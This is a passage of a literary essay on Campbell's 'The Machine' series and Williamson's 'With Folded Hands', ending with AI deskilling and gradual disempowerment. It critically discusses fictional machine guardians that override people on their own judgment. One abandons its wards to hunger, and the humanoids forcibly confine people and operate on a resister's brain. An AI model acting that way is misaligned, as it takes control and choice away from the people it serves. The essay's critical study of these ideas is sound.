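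| Who paid | The people who starved or died in the violence afterwards | Meg, Jan, the independent strain and three thousand years of workers | The Tharoo, who went into exile on Venus |

Comfort accounts for only some of these losses. Humans under the Tharoo worked hard all their lives and still lost the ability to deceive or disobey. The Tharoo had bred it out of them and had also made all the decisions that might have given them practice. The Tharoo lived off human work for just as long and stayed ready to fight, but they lost track of the breeding records once a human was keeping them. The losses depended less on how easy life was than on which tasks and decisions someone else had taken over.

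Only the Tharoo chose to become dependent, and they suffered for it. Leaving did the Machine no harm. No one punished the Tharoo who cut up Meg and killed Jan, because the revolt came three thousand years too late.

The Machine leaves by its own choice, and most of its wards would probably have kept it if they could. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Automation* wrongly says that mankind "breaks free of the benevolent bonds of mechanical cornucopia" in the series that begins with "The Machine". Humans do break free in "Rebellion", but from conquerors who made them work. The mistake matters because people who throw off a guardian have shown that they can plan and act together, and the Machine's wards had shown nothing of the kind. The closest to a rebel among them was Tal Mason, with his forbidden aeroplane.

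### Ease, withdrawal and hardship

Campbell's theory conflates three claims: that ease destroys ability, that removing the guardian restores it, and that hardship under a master restores it. A reader could accept any one and reject the others.

In these stories, ease ruins the Machine's builders, the people of Earth and the settlers' descendants, and in a narrower way the Tharoo. Most people lost their skills once they no longer needed them. Campbell made the hobbyists an exception, since they had the same free food as their neighbours but learned to farm anyway. mporcius plausibly explains that a life without struggle or goals was not very satisfying, so some people returned to difficult things out of boredom, without a famine to force them.

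In "Forgetfulness" (1937), another Stuart story in the same collection, Campbell played with the idea that a people might lose its skills without being worse off. Explorers land on a planet called Rhth, whose inhabitants live in round houses about twenty feet across, a few miles from their ancestors' deserted towers, which are three thousand feet high. The expedition's astronomer sees the inhabitants as heirs deprived of their ancestors' glory, but one of them, Seun, can put a thought into the astronomer's mind without speaking. Campbell called the story unfair and "definitely the wrong answer", and added that children, by which he evidently meant the visitors, have a hard time getting adults to be sensible.

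Losing a skill is a sign of decline only if people can't meet their needs without it. The people of Rhth can, as far as the astronomer can see, but the Machine's wards were so dependent on it that they could not feed themselves for a season.

The stories give much less support to the claim that ability returns once the guardian has gone. The people who coped after the Machine left were mainly those who had taught themselves beforehand. The southern raiders had as strong a motive to take up farming as Mason's group, but they mostly died out.

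Later events count more heavily against the claim. In his introduction to the 1972 paperback of Campbell's collection, Asimov describes a pattern that Campbell preached over and over in the stories. People degenerate through prosperity, harden through disaster, and then climb "toward greater heights than before". "The Machine" has the prosperity, the disaster and the hardening, but the climb never comes. The Machine left so that people could recover, but Mason's descendants go south and stop thinking, and the Tharoo find people who cannot resist them.

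Few decisions have good effects that last 120 generations, and a recovery of even a century or two is worth something. But the Machine's withdrawal did nothing to keep the recovered skills in use, and people who lose a kind guardian before they can look after themselves may end up with a cruel one. While the Machine was on Earth, any conqueror would have had to deal with a power that had mastered antigravity and crossed space. After it left, people had no protection from the Tharoo. The Machine had itself come from another planet and taken charge of the Earth, so it had good reason to know that someone else could.

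E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) had already warned that people who depend on machines for everything will be helpless when the machines break down. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the story as a response to H. G. Wells's optimism about the future. Campbell's Machine chooses to leave because of its theory about people's character, rather than breaking down, but this makes little difference to the people left hungry.

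Campbell's most direct claim was that hardship under a master restores ability. He said that the invaders remade Man. Humans are far more capable by the end of "Rebellion" than Jan was. They had undergone both hard work and selective breeding, but the way the revolt begins suggests that the hard work contributed rather little. The labourers had the hardest lives, and they were still labourers after three thousand years. The revolt grew out of the work of Bar-73-R32, who held a senior post and had access to the breeding records. The humans who recovered most were those with information, responsibility and time to think.

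If Asimov is right that most peoples surrender quickly, a harsh master will usually get obedience. Hardship under such a master can strengthen people only if they resist, and the Tharoo killed the strain that showed signs of resisting. Asimov concedes that Thermopylae gives some support to Campbell's faith in human defiance, but the Spartans who died there already had their ability before the battle, because they had trained for war since boyhood.

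Asimov traces the belief partly to Campbell's temperament. Campbell's ideal man was a white American of northwest European origin, much like himself, and he took his own feelings for the truth about what was worthwhile in mankind. He had great energy and enjoyed a struggle, so he might easily have supposed that struggle is good for everyone.

### Campbell and his writers

Asimov adds that this misconception "had its uses". When Campbell became editor of *Astounding*, he assumed his writers were as energetic and versatile as he was, and his expectations made them more so. Some learned to write above their usual level even when he wasn't there to guide them.

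In *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), Williamson, who wrote for Campbell, recalls that Campbell sent his writers long letters of criticism with specific suggestions. When Williamson proposed a series about engineers who make planets habitable, Campbell suggested that some of those worlds could consist of antimatter, and sent him several letters about how it would behave. Hugo Gernsback, who bought Williamson's first story, never suggested improvements, and Williamson eventually needed a lawyer to get paid.

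Campbell's writers gained ability and kept it, even though he gave them answers, which his own remark about stultifying people seems to condemn. This was probably because they still had to write the stories themselves, and Campbell expected a great deal of them. The Machine could have treated its hobbyists the same way.

The evidence for this is weak. Asimov was writing a tribute to a man he admired, and Campbell, like the Tharoo, selected people as well as training them. Writers who never became publishable were forgotten, so the rest would look impressive even if his letters hadn't helped them.

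### Guardians who refuse to leave

In July 1947, twelve years after "The Machine", Campbell published a story by Williamson about guardians who never decide to leave, "With Folded Hands", in *Astounding*. Its main character, Underhill, sells simple household robots in the town of Two Rivers. One day he finds a new shop with the promise "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm" on its sign (Astounding, 1947).

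The new robots, called humanoids, offer their services free. They take over one job after another and forbid anything that might injure a person. Underhill's wife accepts one as a servant and no longer has to cook, clean or look after the children. Their lodger, a sick old man named Sledge, turns out to have created the humanoids on another planet and then fled from them. He and Underhill build a device to stop them, but it doesn't work.

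The humanoids then operate on Sledge. According to Writing Atlas' summary of *With Folded Hands*, they tell him afterwards that a brain tumour had made him believe he was their creator. Underhill gives in and lets a humanoid drive him home, where there is nothing left for him to do.

The promise on the sign is close to the order the Machine's builders gave it. But the Machine came to judge its work by the life of the race over generations, which gave it a reason to leave. The humanoids judge theirs by whether each person is safe now, so they can never leave, because somebody would get hurt as soon as they did. Either standard can justify terrible things, since the Machine abandoned a whole population to hunger and the humanoids cut into the brains of people who resist them.

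The surgery also destroys the evidence that might have changed the humanoids' minds. Sledge's misery was the clearest sign that they had failed, but after the operation he declares himself happy. A guardian that can alter its wards' feelings will find them content however it treats them. The Machine, by contrast, left because it could see how ignorant its wards had become.

Williamson's case against guardians is stronger than Campbell's in one respect, because it doesn't depend on any theory of decline. Underhill was running a business only days before, and Sledge could still build a complicated device. People suffer because the humanoids won't let them use the skills they still have, and they could go back to work if the humanoids left the next morning.

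Williamson told McCaffery that he wrote the story just after the Second World War, out of a general feeling that inventions made with the best intentions might prove disastrous. In his notes he described the theme as a perfect machine that would be perfectly destructive. He realised only much later that the story's emotional force came from his early childhood on an isolated ranch in the mountains of Mexico. He felt trapped there by people who overprotected him, but he could not hate them because he loved them. His father had built a crib, and his mother, who was terrified of the surroundings, kept him in it when he needed to get out and crawl. A child in a crib is able to learn to crawl, but he will fall behind if he stays there too long, which is the kind of harm that worried Campbell.

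Campbell may have found the story too bleak. At his urging, Williamson gave the novel-length version, *The Humanoids* (1949), a new ending, which The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says "decisively overturned the moral" of the original. The Encyclopedia counts the novel among several by Campbell's writers which argued that robots and computers would be a tremendous asset if people learned to use them responsibly. That argument is compatible with "The Machine" and its sequels, in which the rebels won their freedom with better technology. Campbell had warned against "too darned good a machine", which would leave people with nothing to do, whereas people would still have to learn to use the machines these novels favoured.

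### Lost practice and AI

An ability may weaken within months without practice. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the change with 648 that doctors did without the system in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4 per cent of the later ones.

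Deskilling, or losing an ability by leaving the work to a tool, would explain the fall. Tiredness might also explain it, because the clinics did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in total after the AI arrived. The researchers could not separate the two explanations because they had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. If the doctors did lose skill, their patients were exposed on days without the AI, much as the Machine's wards were, although heredity could play no part in a change over three months.

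*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a danger that can arise without a single guardian. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. As AI takes over more of that work, people lose their influence over these institutions, even if no AI seizes power. Something like this happened to Jan, whom the Tharoo kept alive only as long as they could use him.

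The Machine is a poor model for this danger, because it governed alone and shut everything down on one day. Many competing companies supply AI, so if one failed, only its customers would lose their help. Competition also rules out the Machine's remedy, because if a company withdrew a product it had decided was making people helpless, most of its customers would probably go to a rival.
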